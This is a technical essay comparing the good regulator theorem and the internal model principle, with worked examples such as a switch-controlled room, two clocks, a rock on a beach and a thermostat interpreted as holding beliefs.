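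Assumption 3 is stricter than Wonham's error feedback condition in one respect. Suppose the shed's controller reads the weather directly from an outdoor thermometer and changes the setting to w + 1. Since c + e = w, the update α is the same function as before, so the device satisfies Wonham's condition even though it doesn't use the error. Assumption 3 requires the controller's next state to be the same for every input that occurs in the regulated system, including inputs that never occur together with its present state. If we treat the thermometer's reading as the controller's input, the device fails this requirement, because a different reading would change its next setting. The stricter condition therefore better distinguishes a controller that runs its own copy of the weather's dynamics from one that keeps measuring the weather.

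### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

Another reader of *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seemed "extremely trivial". The updates are deterministic, so the present joint state determines the sequence of later joint states. Detectability matches sequences of joint states with sequences of controller states. Autonomy means that the present controller state determines the sequence of controller states. Together, these assumptions match joint states with controller states, which is the theorem's result. The reader concluded that the theorem assumes its conclusion.

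Harwood replied that this "sounds about right". According to Harwood, Wonham adds the claim that real controllers naturally meet these assumptions when they are working properly, so the match exists in actual systems. Harwood thought this claim obviously had problems too, but elsewhere calls the proof correct and accepts that the linear version applies to a wide range of useful control systems.

The conclusion of any valid proof follows from its premises, so it matters more whether we could establish the premises without first finding the model. For the shed, we mostly could. A wiring diagram would show that the controller receives only the error. A temperature record would show that the shed is comfortable in every phase of the weather and recovers when somebody moves the heater's dial. Neither involves searching the controller for a three-step cycle, yet the theorem implies that it contains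 one. Not every controller with the same wiring does. The one that changes the setting to c + e has no such cycle, and it is never right for two steps in a row.

Detectability is easier to criticize as circular, since showing that the controller behaves differently for each state in A nearly amounts to showing that the match is one-to-one. Sometimes detectability follows from the task. In the shed, each phase of the weather needs its own setting, so any controller that keeps the shed comfortable must distinguish the phases. The task then determines the detail in the model, just as ψ determined how much detail the good regulator theorem's h had to preserve. The theorem needs detectability only for the one-to-one match. Without detectability, the controller's rule still matches the exosystem's, though perhaps with much of the detail missing.

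The reply to the objection therefore depends on whether real controllers meet the conditions. Integral controllers in stable linear loops come very close. A controller that keeps using its sensor readings while everything is on target does not, however well it performs, so we can't use this theorem to infer from its success that it contains a model.

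## The two theorems applied to one controller

Two controllers can perform equally well even though only one of them simulates the weather internally. A room with two kinds of day is enough to show this, and to show which theorem's conditions distinguish the controllers. The example and its calculations are original to this report.

Suppose hot and cold days alternate, and a single unit can either cool or heat a room. The room is comfortable if the unit cools on hot days and heats on cold ones.

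A lookup table can run the unit by mapping today's weather to tomorrow's action. If today is hot, the unit heats tomorrow, and if today is cold, it cools tomorrow.

Another way is to use a switch that automatically flips between "cool" and "heat" every night. Its only input is an error signal, which cancels that night's flip if the room was uncomfortable during the day.

| Today's weather | Today's action | Lookup table's action tomorrow | Switch's action tomorrow |
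| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hot | cool | heat | heat (no error, so it flips) |
| hot | heat | heat | heat (error, so it stays) |
| cold | heat | cool | cool (no error, so it flips) |
| cold | cool | cool | cool (error, so it stays) |

The two devices choose the same action in every row. Whatever the starting position, both are right from the second day onwards.

### Which conditions each device meets

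For Conant and Ashby's theorem, let S be the day's weather, R the unit's action and Z whether the room is comfortable. Half the days are hot and half are cold. Once settled, both devices cool on every hot day and heat on every cold day, so the outcome entropy is zero and the action is the same function h of the weather for both. Each device is therefore a simplest optimal regulator.

Wonham's abstract theorem also applies to both. The target set contains two joint states, hot weather with "cool" and cold weather with "heat". Wonham explains error feedback as the controller being "externally driven only when" the system is off target. The lookup table doesn't fit this, because the weather drives it every day. But the formal condition requires only that, on target, the controller's present state determines its next one. On target, "cool" occurs only on hot days, and after a hot day the table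 always chooses "heat", so the condition holds. Stability, perfect regulation and detectability hold too. By this theorem, the lookup table contains an internal model, since its actions alternate as the weather does.

The shed with an outdoor thermometer raised the same problem, and Baltieri and colleagues' Assumption 3 again leads to a different answer. In their setup the controller's only input comes from the plant, so we have to count the sensor and its reading as part of the plant. The assumption also covers pairs that never occur together on target, so the lookup table has to satisfy it when "cool" is paired with a cold day as well as with a hot one. In the table, "cool" is followed by "heat" on a hot day, but it would be followed by "cool" again on a cold day. The table fails the assumption because its next state depends on its input.

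The switch passes. While the room is comfortable its input is always "no error", which leaves no mismatched pairs to consider.

### Cutting the sensor wire

The difference becomes visible if someone cuts the wire from the sensor while the room is comfortable. The switch then receives no error signal, just as before, and it keeps flipping in step with the weather. The lookup table needs a reading. If its input sticks at "hot", it heats every day and the room is uncomfortable on every hot day. If the input sticks at "cold", the cold days are uncomfortable instead. (This assumes that a dead wire carries no signal and that the switch treats no signal as no error.)

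Wonham's formal condition can't distinguish the devices because it refers only to the joint update α, which describes the system with its wires intact. Cutting the wire changes α differently for each device.

The lookup table contains some knowledge of the weather. "If today is hot, heat tomorrow" is a good rule only because a cold day follows a hot one, and whoever wrote the entries had to know that. But the device can't step forward without a sensor reading. Suppose we connect the table's output to its own input, so that "cool" counts as a reading of "hot" and "heat" as a reading of "cold". It then alternates without a sensor, like the switch but without the switch's correction. The rule hasn't changed, so whether the device has an internal model in the stricter sense depends on whether its input comes from the sensor or from its own output.

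The switch also does better, for a different reason, if an electrician reverses the connections so that the unit heats when told to cool and cools when told to heat. The lookup table gives the same commands as before, and the room is uncomfortable every day. The switch gets an error signal on the first day, skips one flip, and is right from then on. The switch is therefore robust to a change in the plant, which the lookup table cannot be because it never receives information about the room.

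By Conant and Ashby's measure, though, the lookup table is still optimal after the fault, because a room that is uncomfortable every day has an outcome entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

### Weather decided by a coin

Now suppose that a fair coin decides each morning whether the day will be hot or cold. Half the days are still hot in the long run, so p(S) has not changed. The proof of the 1970 theorem never uses the order of the days, so for the theorem this is the same problem as before. A regulator that reads the weather each morning and acts at once, cooling on hot days and heating on cold ones, keeps the room comfortable every day. Its action is a function of the weather, as the theorem requires.

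The two original devices now fail, because both choose each day's action the day before. They take the right action on half the days, which gives an outcome entropy of 1 bit. A more elaborate switch would also fail, because any deterministic controller that runs by itself follows a schedule fixed in advance, and the chance that a given schedule matches the coin flips for thirty days is about one in a billion. No autonomous copy of this weather is possible, so the internal model principle does not apply, even though the morning reader regulates the room perfectly.

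Harwood's *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* contrasts the two theorems in general terms. Controllers in the good regulator theorem and its extensions respond to the environment but do not model how it changes, whereas controllers under the internal model principle model how it changes but do not respond to its state. Harwood thinks the principle's notion of a model is better because it includes how the environment changes, and would like to combine the two approaches.

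A combination would have to cover weather between the two extremes. Suppose each day differs from the day before with probability 0.9. A device that fixes its action a day ahead should assume the weather will change, and it will be right nine days in ten, with an outcome entropy of about 0.47 bits. The lookup table does this, and so does the switch as long as its error signal works. With the wire cut, a repeat in the weather puts the switch out of step until the next repeat, so in the long run it is right on only half the days.

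The working switch thus performs as well as any device with a day's delay can, through its own cycle and the corrections together. The internal model principle does not apply to it, because regulation is no longer perfect. Harwood's extension of the 1970 theorem to partial information does apply, but implies only that the action depends on the forecast.

### The theorems side by side

| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle, linear version | Internal model principle, abstract version |
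| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is modelled | The state of the regulated system | The dynamics of the exosystem | The dynamics of the exosystem, as far as the controller's behaviour reveals them |
| What the controller sees | The full state | The error | Not specified, but on target its next state must follow from its present one |
| Time | None | Continuous, with the result holding in the limit | Discrete steps, with the system on target after finitely many |
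| Randomness | States occur with fixed probabilities | None | None |
| Success criterion | Lowest possible outcome entropy | Error goes to zero, even after small changes in the plant | The system reaches the target set and stays there |
| Key premise | Exact optimality with no redundant randomness | Robustness of perfect regulation | Autonomy of the controller on target |
| Conclusion | The action is a function of the state | The controller contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output | The controller's states and updates match the exosystem's one to one |

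Ruffini makes a similar comparison and lists the lack of an explicit claim about stability among the 1970 theorem's limitations. The theorem could hardly cover stability, which concerns how a system behaves after a disturbance, because Conant and Ashby's states do not follow one another in time.

The linear version of the principle and the abstract version in the table (Assertion 1) have different key premises, so different tests separate the lookup table from the switch. Reversing the connections separates them by the linear standard, and cutting the wire separates them by the standard of Assumption 3.

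### Is error feedback inferior?

Conant and Ashby have a low opinion of error feedback because, they claim, it cannot reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. This seems to conflict with Wonham's final error of exactly zero, but both claims are correct for the cases they were meant to cover.

Conant and Ashby take their claim from a 1969 paper by Conant. Conant sorted regulators by what happens to the information that flows from the disturbance to the outcome. Under error control, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator only after the disturbance has passed through the system. If the outcome never varied, it would carry no information about the disturbance and the regulator would have nothing to respond to, so some variation has to remain. A regulator that senses the disturbance directly does not have this limit.

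This argument is sound if the disturbance keeps supplying new information. The coin supplies one new bit every day, and a regulator that receives it only through the room becoming uncomfortable receives it too late. Alternating weather supplies only one bit in total, which is whether the sequence started hot or cold. The switch may be in the wrong position on the first day, but the error signal then supplies the missing bit, and the switch's position stores it. After that, the outcome can stop varying because the regulator needs no further information.

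The internal model principle assumes an exosystem of this second kind, whose present state determines its whole future. The exosystem can have many more than two states, and the controller may have to observe the error for a long time to work out which one the exosystem is in, but the amount it has to learn doesn't grow from day to day.

Once settled, the switch itself generates the input that keeps the error at zero, as Bin and colleagues require of any controller that measures only the error. It starts heating on a cold day before the room gets cold, which is what Conant and Ashby admired in cause-controlled regulation. The only difference is that the switch gets its information about the weather from its own position rather than from a sensor, as a cause-controlled regulator would.

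The two theorems also cover different outcomes, since only Conant and Ashby include the early deviations. If the switch starts in the wrong position, a record of the first hundred days has one uncomfortable day and an entropy of about 0.08 bits. Over the first thousand days, the entropy is about 0.01 bits. It approaches zero as the record gets longer but never reaches it, because the record includes the first day.

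In a linear loop, the error usually shrinks toward zero without reaching it, so the exact temperature keeps changing slightly. But if we sort temperatures into bands, the share of time spent outside the band around the setting tends to zero, however narrow the band is.

The early errors matter more if the weather often breaks its pattern. Suppose it repeats itself on one random day each week. The switch then has one uncomfortable day a week, which gives an entropy of about 0.59 bits, while the regulator that reads the weather each morning has none. If a single large error is fatal to a system, zero error in the limit does little to protect it, so Conant and Ashby's preference is reasonable.

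But "inferior" is too strong as a general verdict. The morning reader needs a sensor for the right cause and a correct rule for responding to it. If the electrician reverses the connections, the morning reader is wrong every day and receives no signal that anything has changed. Conant and Ashby's own cow has both kinds of control, with the error-controlled reflex as a backup. A designer who could include both would probably do the same.

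Conant and Ashby ranked regulators that receive the disturbance directly above those driven by error, and claimed a stronger kind of modelling for them. Francis and Wonham's result implies the opposite order for modelling, because the controller driven by error must contain a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. A controller that senses the disturbance continuously can work with just a rule for responding to it.

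### Is the principle a formal version of the 1970 theorem?

Reference works and research papers often present the internal model principle as the explicit or formal version of Conant and Ashby's theorem. Some authors are more guarded. Baltieri and colleagues write that the principle "in some sense formalises" the earlier claims, and Ruffini describes it as the rigorous statement that fills a "similar conceptual niche".

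There is little historical evidence that the internal model principle came from the good regulator theorem. Francis and Wonham's 1975 paper cites six works, none of them by Conant or Ashby. In his 2018 account of the principle's background, Wonham doesn't mention the 1970 theorem either. He does mention Otto Smith, who built an internal model into a scheme for predictive control, and cites Smith's 1958 book. Wonham and his co-workers did know some of Conant's work, since in 1974 they cited his 1969 paper on information in regulation. Some influence is therefore possible, but engineers could already have got the idea of putting a model inside a controller from their own field.

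The logical case is even weaker, because the premises of the 1970 theorem do not imply the principle's conclusion, however carefully one formalises them. The lookup table is optimal by Conant and Ashby's standard but has no autonomous copy of the weather, and the morning reader is optimal in a climate where no such copy can exist. The copy comes from robustness or autonomy on target, and Conant and Ashby assume neither.

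Wonham's conditions also lead to a result that resembles Conant and Ashby's conclusion. Once a system that meets them has settled, each state of the weather goes with exactly one state of the controller, so any action that depends only on the controller's state is also a function of the weather. This follows from the way the system settles, not from minimising entropy.

Ruffini argues that the 1970 good regulator theorem is the more general result, and that the internal model principle is its special case for exact regulation. Ruffini's example is an on/off thermostat that lets the temperature cycle within a band. It has no integrator, so it cannot hold the temperature exactly at the setting, but Ruffini still counts it as a regulator that carries a simple model of the house and the weather.

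That is a fair conclusion under Ruffini's own definition, which is based on how much information the regulator shares with the world. The 1970 theorem, however, applies only to optimal regulators. A thermostat with an integrator could hold the temperature steadier, in which case the on/off thermostat is not optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The two theorems still differ when regulation is exact, as it is with the lookup table.

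A more modest version of the claim is defensible. Conant and Ashby defined a homomorphism between machines with internal states, although their proof doesn't use it. The abstract internal model principle establishes a relation of this kind for controllers that are autonomous on target. Baltieri and colleagues regard their own definition of a model as close in spirit to Conant and Ashby's paper and to later work on the principle. Bin and colleagues, following Sontag, treat the principle as a "mold" for many theorems rather than a single result, and its resemblance to the 1970 paper is easier to see at that level than in any one proof.

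Even on this reading, the switch models only the alternation of the weather, while Conant and Ashby's title is about a model of the system being regulated, which here is the room. The switch contains nothing about the room, which is why it could recover when the electrician reversed the connections. Anyone who cites the internal model principle as the rigorous form of the title has to show that the controller in question meets the extra conditions, and accept that it models the disturbances rather than the system.

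## Whether copied dynamics are more than correlation

The conclusion of the internal model principle is that two sequences of states match, and sequences can match without being connected. The principle still usually counts as more structural than the good regulator theorem, because it describes the controller's own states and the rule by which they change.

Harwood encountered this problem while trying to turn the principle into a selection theorem, which would show that anything that optimises its surroundings must contain a world model. Harwood identifies seven shortfalls. One is that real controllers often keep correcting themselves from their sensors while on target, so they are not autonomous. Two more concern correlation. Harwood finds no causal link between the world and the model, and thinks the conditions are too easy to satisfy.

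### Two clocks

Harwood imagines two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, both showing the right time. Each position of one clock corresponds to exactly one position of the other, and ticking preserves the match, so each clock is a model of the other in the internal model principle's sense. Yet if somebody turns back the Brighton clock or smashes it, the Aberystwyth clock is unaffected. Harwood concludes that this kind of modelling is "purely correlational", and has to be, because the controller is autonomous.

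Whether the clocks satisfy the principle's conditions depends on which version is used. In *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood lists the conditions from Wonham's 1976 paper. These assume a set of good states that the system never leaves, but don't cover how it gets there. The clocks meet these conditions because once they agree, they keep agreeing. Wonham's 2018 note also requires internal stability, meaning that the system must reach that set from every starting state. The clocks don't meet this requirement. Two clocks with 12 positions each have 144 joint states, and they agree in only 12 of them. None of the other 132 ever leads to agreement, because if the Aberystwyth clock starts an hour fast, for example, it stays an hour fast.

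Any other unconnected pair would fail too, as long as the exosystem cycles through two or more states. If the exosystem had no influence on the controller, even through the plant, then two runs that differed only in where the exosystem started on its cycle would take the controller through the same sequence of states. At every step, however, the exosystem's state would differ between the runs. Once both runs had settled, the same controller state would accompany two exosystem states, which contradicts the one-to-one match that the theorem proves. Such an exosystem must therefore influence any controller that meets the full conditions, at least when the system is off target.

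*Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, another explanation of Wonham's theorem, contains an example of a controller that does. A target moves one square to the right at every step around a ring. A pursuer does the same if it is on the target's square, and otherwise waits. On a ring of 12 squares, the pursuer is like a clock that stops when it is wrong and starts again when it is right. If it is three squares ahead, it waits three steps. If it is one square behind, it waits 11. All 144 joint states lead to agreement, and the pursuer meets Wonham's other conditions as well. (The switch that controlled the room with hot and cold days follows the same rule on a ring of two squares.)

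If somebody moves the target to a different square, the pursuer eventually synchronizes with it again. Harwood's argument from autonomy therefore doesn't apply to controllers that meet the full conditions. These controllers are autonomous only while the system is on target. An intervention that puts the exosystem out of sync with the controller takes the system off target, and the controller then has to respond.

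The full conditions can still hold for two unconnected systems that run down. For example, two egg timers might count down from at most five minutes and stop at zero, with the target that they show the same time. Whatever their starting times, both eventually reach zero and agree from then on. All of Wonham's conditions hold, although neither timer affects the other. Sontag's version of the principle would exclude this case, because it requires the exosystem to keep returning close to where it started.

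### A rock on a beach

Harwood's other example comes from a paper by Imran Thobani. As Harwood retells it, a radioactive rock lies by the sea. Its radioactivity falls predictably, so anyone who measures it can work out how many hours have passed since the start of the day, and in particular whether the number is even or odd. One wave arrives every hour, and high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where later waves don't affect it. From then on, the rock's state reveals the wave:

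| Where the rock is | Hours passed | Wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| beach | even | high |
| beach | odd | low |
| seabed | even | low |
| seabed | odd | high |

After the first wave, the rock changes entirely by itself, and its state always determines the wave. By Harwood's conditions, the rock has an internal model of the waves, although nobody would call it a controller. According to Harwood, Thobani argues that one can construct such cases almost wherever a controller contains something that works as a clock, because many regular processes can be matched one to one with suitably divided time.

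The rock fails one of the four assumptions that Baltieri and colleagues identify. Assumption 4 allows exactly one settled joint state for each state of the environment, but the table has four settled states for two kinds of wave. The rock fails Wonham's stability condition for the same reason. The settled set can contain only one joint state for each wave. It could include the two beach rows, for instance, but a rock on the seabed would never reach them.

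An objector could avoid this by relabelling the rock's states. If we merge the first and last rows into one state and the middle two into another, the rock alternates between them every hour and each kind of wave corresponds to exactly one state, so Assumption 4 holds. Whether the rock also meets the stability condition depends on which starting states we allow. If every history begins with the rock at the water's edge at hour zero, it settles after one wave and meets all of Wonham's conditions. But if a child might carry the rock from the beach into the sea, its state would indicate the wrong wave from then on, and it would fail the stability condition.

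Wonham forms the joint states from all combinations of the parts' states, including mismatched ones, so the rock fails. The clocks, too, pass only if we leave out the 132 pairs in which they disagree. The theorem with its full conditions therefore withstands the objection, but the objection restricts how anyone can apply it. A record of a pursuer and its target moving in step looks exactly like a record of two unconnected clocks that both show the right time, so to tell the two cases apart we need to know what happens when the parts get out of step.

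### Trivial models

Baltieri and colleagues define a trivial model for this kind of problem. Suppose a system consists of two parts, M and F, and that each part runs by itself:

update(m, f) = (update_M(m), update_F(f))

Ignoring f gives a map from the full system onto M that passes the clock test, so M is a model of the full system by their general definition. They call it trivial because knowing m reveals nothing about f. They stress that the model is trivial because the dynamics split into two separate parts, not because the map ignores one of them. If m influenced f, the same map could be informative.

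By this definition, the Aberystwyth clock is a trivial model of the two clocks together, which is the right result. Under Assumption 2, the system must end up in the settled set S* wherever it starts. The gap between the clocks never changes, so S* must include all 144 pairs of positions, and every pair must therefore count as on target. When the Aberystwyth clock shows three o'clock, the Brighton clock may be in any of its 12 positions.

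If we consider only the 12 pairs in which the clocks agree, however, the Aberystwyth clock's state determines the state of the whole system. The same is true of the pursuer's state when it is on target, and both systems cycle through the same 12 joint states. No definition that uses only these states can distinguish the two systems. Whether the match is trivial depends on states that the system never visits while the match holds.

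Virgo and colleagues also distinguish trivial cases, such as a doorstop, from substantial ones, such as a detective who looks for clues, talks to witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's state keeps changing with what the investigation turns up, and the next step depends on that state. They call such a system "intertwined" with its environment, but leave a fuller account to later work.

### Harwood's other four shortfalls

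The internal model principle describes the controller's rule only when the system is on target. Harwood compares this to having a detailed model of Utopia but no model of the world as it is.

The pursuer gets back on target without a model of the bad states. It can detect only whether it shares a square with the target, not how far away the target is. It recovers by waiting, which works because the target always comes round again. A pursuer that could detect the distance and move two squares at a time would catch a target one square ahead in a single step instead of 11, so a model of the bad states makes recovery faster in this example. Speed may matter a great deal where mistakes do serious harm or the target doesn't come back, and Harwood's expectation that successful agents model many bad states is more plausible in those cases.

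A related complaint is that the principle doesn't address optimisation. In Harwood's version, the system starts in good states, and the theorem doesn't describe how it got there or what would happen if something pushed it out. Wonham's stability condition requires a return to the settled set, but this is an assumption, and the theorem doesn't explain how the controller achieves it. The theorem also doesn't distinguish degrees of success. A recovery in 11 steps counts as much as a recovery in one, and a room that is slightly too warm is off target in the same way as a room that is far too hot.

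The third shortfall is the absence of randomness. If the waves sometimes broke their pattern at random, the rock would in the long run be right only half the time, like the switch with its error wire cut. Harwood points out that a controller can keep up with random changes only if the environment has a causal effect on it. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* argues in partial defence that the theorem is about systems that have already settled, many of which may be at least approximately deterministic. That seems fair for a system whose disturbances die away or average out, but it doesn't help with the well-insulated room, where the effects of draughts add up.

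Finally, Harwood objects that the controller need not do anything. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* makes a similar point and compares the controller to a self-driving car whose movements leave its environment in the same state.

Part of this is true by definition, since a controller never influences the exosystem. Whether it must influence the plant depends on how we define the target. For the clocks and the pursuer, the target is agreement with the controller's own state, and there is no plant to act on. Baltieri and colleagues define the target by the environment and the plant alone, which is natural when the goal is a comfortable room. If the target is defined this way and the exosystem cycles through two or more states, Wonham's full conditions rule out an idle controller.

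To see why, suppose the controller has no effect on the room. Once the system has settled, we start two runs from different points in the weather's cycle, with the controller reset to the same state in both. The room stays on target because the controller can't disturb it. By the error feedback condition, the controller then runs by itself and goes through the same states in both runs. Stability requires the controller to come to match the weather in both runs, but it can't, because the weather differs between them at every step.

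Harwood concludes that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. Adding stability doesn't change this. When a coin decides the weather, the morning reader succeeds without meeting the conditions. The switch meets all of them when hot and cold days alternate, but a two-position device is hardly an agent.

### Response and use

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early answers asked only for a map from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions agree. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger and his coauthors respond by requiring agreement after interventions too. If L is the detailed system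 and H the simpler model, the condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on L, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on H, and τ translates the states of L into those of H. Intervening on the system and then translating must give the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the model. This adds interventions to the clock test, so it also covers what would happen if something changed.

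Applied to a controller and its surroundings, this idea rules out the two clocks, since moving the hands in Brighton destroys the match. The pursuer does better. After somebody moves the target, the match fails for up to 11 steps and then returns. But the pursuer can't recover from a change in the target's speed. Suppose the target begins to move two squares at a time. If the pursuer starts on the target's square, it falls one square behind after the first step. It then waits while the gap grows to 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 squares and returns to 1, so it never catches the target again. Anyone who claims that a system responds to interventions therefore has to specify which ones.

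Responding to the world is also not enough, because a system may contain an accurate copy of the world that does nothing. Suppose the morning reader runs the heating and cooling unit, while a counter in the same box tracks the weather and corrects itself whenever the pattern breaks. If no wire leads out of the counter, somebody could set it to the wrong day without affecting the room. Geiger and colleagues follow a philosophical tradition in which an internal state represents something by having an appropriate causal role, with causes upstream and effects downstream. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar view, in which internal states have content if they depend stably on features of the environment and the agent can use this dependence to guide action. The counter doesn't meet either standard, because the weather affects it but it has no effect on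 what the system does.

The switch with its error wire cut still determines what the unit does, but it no longer responds to the weather. The working switch does both, as one experiment shows. If somebody flips it by hand on a hot morning, the unit heats the room, so the switch's position affects what the controller does. By the next day, the error signal has reset the switch to match the weather.

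Researchers who study neural networks use interventions for the same purpose. They often train a simple function, called a probe, to read some fact about the world from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues note that a probe may succeed even if the network doesn't use the fact, so researchers also change the activity and see whether the output changes. They also count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function could not read it directly from the input. For example, simple counts of which words occur together roughly capture some relations between countries and capitals, so a network trained on those counts could pass the relations along without learning them. The lookup table likewise gets the weather from its input, whereas the switch's usual input, "no error", doesn't reveal the weather.

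Using interventions as evidence can become circular. Richens and colleagues warn that assuming an agent adapts well to interventions is nearly the same as assuming it has a causal world model, so we would learn little from a theorem that starts from this premise and concludes that the agent has such a model. Wonham's stability condition is open to a milder form of this complaint, because it assumes that the controller recovers from every mismatch, and the theorem needs that assumption to exclude the clocks. An experiment on a particular device avoids the problem, because we can flip a switch and watch what happens to the room without assuming anything about models.

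Even then, the result can depend on how we divide the device into parts. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two agree, checks whether the last two agree, and outputs whether these two answers agree. Forcing the first answer to change reverses the output. They compare it with a second circuit that also checks the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. In this circuit, forcing the first pair's answer to change has no effect on the output. Yet a one-to-one relabelling of the second circuit's variables turns it into the first. Changing only the first answer in the first circuit then corresponds to changing two variables together in the second. Whether the second circuit uses its check of the first pair therefore depends on which changes we count as a single intervention.

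## Models as beliefs an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues accept that whether a device has a model can depend on how somebody describes it, and they define a model in terms of an observer. Under this definition, an agent has a model of its environment if an observer can assign each of the agent's states a set of possible environment states, and if these sets change as a reasoner's beliefs would when the agent acts and senses. Their theorem, published in August 2025, implies that every good regulator, even a doorstop, has a model in this sense.

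The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, gave the beliefs a mathematical form. Their interpretation map assigns each internal state of a device a probability distribution over something hidden, such as the bias of a coin. The map is consistent if, after every input, the distribution assigned to the device's new state matches the result of updating the old one by Bayes' theorem. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals and actions. The 2025 theorem uses a simpler kind of belief, a set of possibilities without probabilities.

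### Beliefs as sets

At each step, an agent in state x takes an action r(x). The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state y′ and sending a sensor reading s. The agent then moves to state u(x, s). All of this is deterministic, but the reading may not reveal which state the environment is in.

The observer chooses a good set G of joint states (x, y). G can describe the environment, such as the temperature of a room with a thermostat, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set, so it needs to succeed from at least one starting state, whereas Wonham's stability condition requires success from all of them.

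A belief map b assigns to each agent state x the set b(x) of environment states that the observer interprets the agent as considering possible. The agent counts as certain if b(x) has one member, and as knowing nothing if b(x) contains every environment state.

To see how such beliefs should change, imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set B. The person takes action a and gets reading s. Some states in B would have produced a different reading, so the person rules them out, and works out where the others would have led:

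update(B, a, s) = {y′ : some y in B responds to a by moving to y′ and sending s}

The belief map is consistent if, for every agent state x and every reading s,

update(b(x), r(x), s) ⊆ b(u(x, s))

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The second set may be larger, because Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget, but it must include everything still consistent with the evidence.

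The update needs a rule for how the environment responds to actions. This rule is the model that the observer attributes to the agent, and it need not match the real environment.

### A thermostat with two states

Suppose a room's temperature can be at level 1, 2, 3 or 4. The temperature rises one level per step while the heater is on and falls one level per step while the heater is off, but it never goes above 4 or below 1. After each step, a sensor reports "low" for levels 1 and 2 and "high" for levels 3 and 4. The thermostat turns the heater on after "low" and off after "high", so its two states are "on" and "off". The goal is to keep the room from ever reaching level 4.

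One regulating set contains the three joint states ticked here:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| off | | | ✓ | |

From (on, 1) the room warms to level 2, the sensor reports "low", and the heater stays on. From (on, 2) the room warms to level 3 and the heater turns off. From (off, 3) the room cools to level 2 and the heater turns on again. Every ticked state leads to a ticked state, and the room is not at level 4 in any of them.

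Reading the table row by row gives the belief map b(on) = {1, 2} and b(off) = {3}. There are four combinations of state and reading to check:

| State and reading | Updated belief | Next state | Belief attributed to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on, "low" | {2} | on | {1, 2} |
| on, "high" | {3} | off | {3} |
| off, "low" | {2} | on | {1, 2} |
| off, "high" | none | off | {3} |

The map is consistent. In the first and third rows the thermostat counts as forgetting, because the evidence shows that the room is at level 2 but the "on" state stands for "1 or 2". The reading in the last row cannot occur if the attributed belief is true, so the rule places no constraint on that row.

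### Why the two descriptions are the same

The general proof uses a table with a row for each agent state, a column for each environment state, and a tick for each joint state in R. The environment states ticked in row x form the set b(x). Sets of ticks and belief maps therefore correspond one to one, so R and b contain the same information.

Take any ticked pair (x, y). In one step, the environment moves to y′ and sends s, and the agent moves to u(x, s). The system never leaves R if the new pair is always also ticked, meaning y′ is always in b(u(x, s)).

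Next, we group the ticked pairs by agent state x and the reading s they produce. The new environment states in each group are exactly the members of update(b(x), r(x), s). By definition, b is consistent exactly when, for every group, all of these states lie in b(u(x, s)). So when the attributed model is the environment itself, the system never leaves R if and only if b is consistent.

A joint state has a tick when the attributed belief is true, meaning that the environment is in one of the states the agent is taken to consider possible. If the system never leaves a set of ticked states once it is in it, then true beliefs in that set lead only to true beliefs.

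The goal can also be stated in terms of beliefs. For each agent state x, let n(x) be the set of environment states that satisfy the goal when the agent is in x. R lies inside G exactly when b(x) ⊆ n(x) for every x, meaning the agent always counts as believing that its goal is met. R is non-empty exactly when b(x) is non-empty for at least one x. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when it has a consistent belief map that satisfies both conditions.

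### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop holds a door open by lying there. It has one state, one action and one possible reading, even if its environment and the regulating set R are complicated. The observer must therefore attribute the same belief to it at all times, that the environment is somewhere in R. This belief updates consistently because a system in R stays in R. Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial because the beliefs do not depend in any interesting way on the agent's state, and they doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

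The beliefs attributed to their detective change as evidence comes in. Suppose there are four suspects, so the first belief is {1, 2, 3, 4}. A witness might clear suspects 1 and 4, reducing the belief to {2, 3}, and a fingerprint might then reduce it to {2}. If the goal is never to accuse an innocent person, the state in which the detective accuses suspect 2 meets that goal only when suspect 2 is guilty, so the only belief that can be attributed to that state is {2}.

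The theorem applies equally to the doorstop and the detective. Virgo and colleagues use the same reasoning to account for the artificial life agents that seem to have no model. By this definition, those agents do have models, though perhaps trivial ones.

Whether a trivial model is enough depends on the task. A heater that is permanently off also keeps the room below level 4, with the unchanging belief {1, 2, 3}. But if the room has to stay at level 2 or 3, every successful device must heat at level 2 and not at level 3. Since a device's action depends only on its own state, no state can occur at both levels. Each belief in use must therefore contain a single level, and the device needs more than one state.

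### What the generality costs

The theorem covers every good regulator because it assumes nothing beyond the definition of regulation. It doesn't require minimal entropy, autonomy on target, or an agent that observes the whole environment. Virgo and colleagues write that the belief map and the goal map are the sets R and G "in disguise". They expect the result to extend easily to systems with several possible next states, but less easily to probabilistic ones.

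For the same reason, the theorem provides little information about how a regulator works. Someone who knows that a device regulates its environment learns nothing more about the device from the fact that it has a consistent belief map. Virgo and colleagues themselves reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must start building a regulator by building a model.

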